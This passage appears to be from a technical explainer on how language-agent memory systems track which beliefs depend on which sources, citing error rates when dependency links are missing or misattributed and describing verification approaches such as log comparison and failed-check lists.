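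Doyle's system received its reasons from the program that made the inferences. An agent's reasons usually come from a language model that reads a conversation and writes down what seems to depend on what, so the model can miss a dependency or record one that doesn't exist.

A missing link is more dangerous than a false one, which only causes extra checks. In Tether's experiments, when 5, 10 and 20 percent of the links were deleted at random, the agent published 5.8, 10.5 and 21.2 percent of the objects with a failure further up the chain. Longer chains are more likely to break, because one gap is enough. If each link has a 10 percent chance of being missing, a chain of three breaks with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent.

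Links are easiest to lose when the reason and the conclusion arrive at different times. Tether's error rate was 0.6 percent when users stated the dependencies in the session in which the objects were checked, 9.4 percent when they stated them in an earlier session, and 22.1 percent when they stated them in a later one. The agent published only 1 of the 370 failing objects whose chain was complete, but 40 of the 81 with a missing link. The error rate also depended on the model, reaching 30 percent with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B writing the memory and acting on it, even when users stated everything together.

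A recorded reason can also be plausible but wrong. The support agent might record that its plan note came from the billing system, because such facts usually do, when it actually came from the misread thread. When somebody later discovers the misreading and withdraws the thread, the software will find no beliefs that depend on it. The note will therefore remain, credited to a more reliable source than its real one.

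Software can catch some of these invented reasons by comparing the stated reasons with a log of what the session read. If the session never opened the billing system, the billing record can't be the reason. The comparison doesn't show which of the items the session read influenced the belief, which is what MemLineage has to estimate.

Asking a model to check the links helps only partly. StateGraph uses the same model to propose a link, test it and look for other support, so one misunderstanding can pass all three steps. Its final set of links scored 61.7 out of 100 against the correct ones. *TRACE* (2026) also has a model propose possible invalidations and then verify each one against the original observations. It notes that this doesn't guarantee finding every hidden dependency. TRACE applies explicit withdrawals without asking a model to infer anything, which is a good reason for users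 and tools to state them.

Some withdrawals will stay unfinished, for example because the billing system is down when the agent tries to recheck entry A. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends keeping a list of failed checks and including them in the next revision, together with everything that depends on them.
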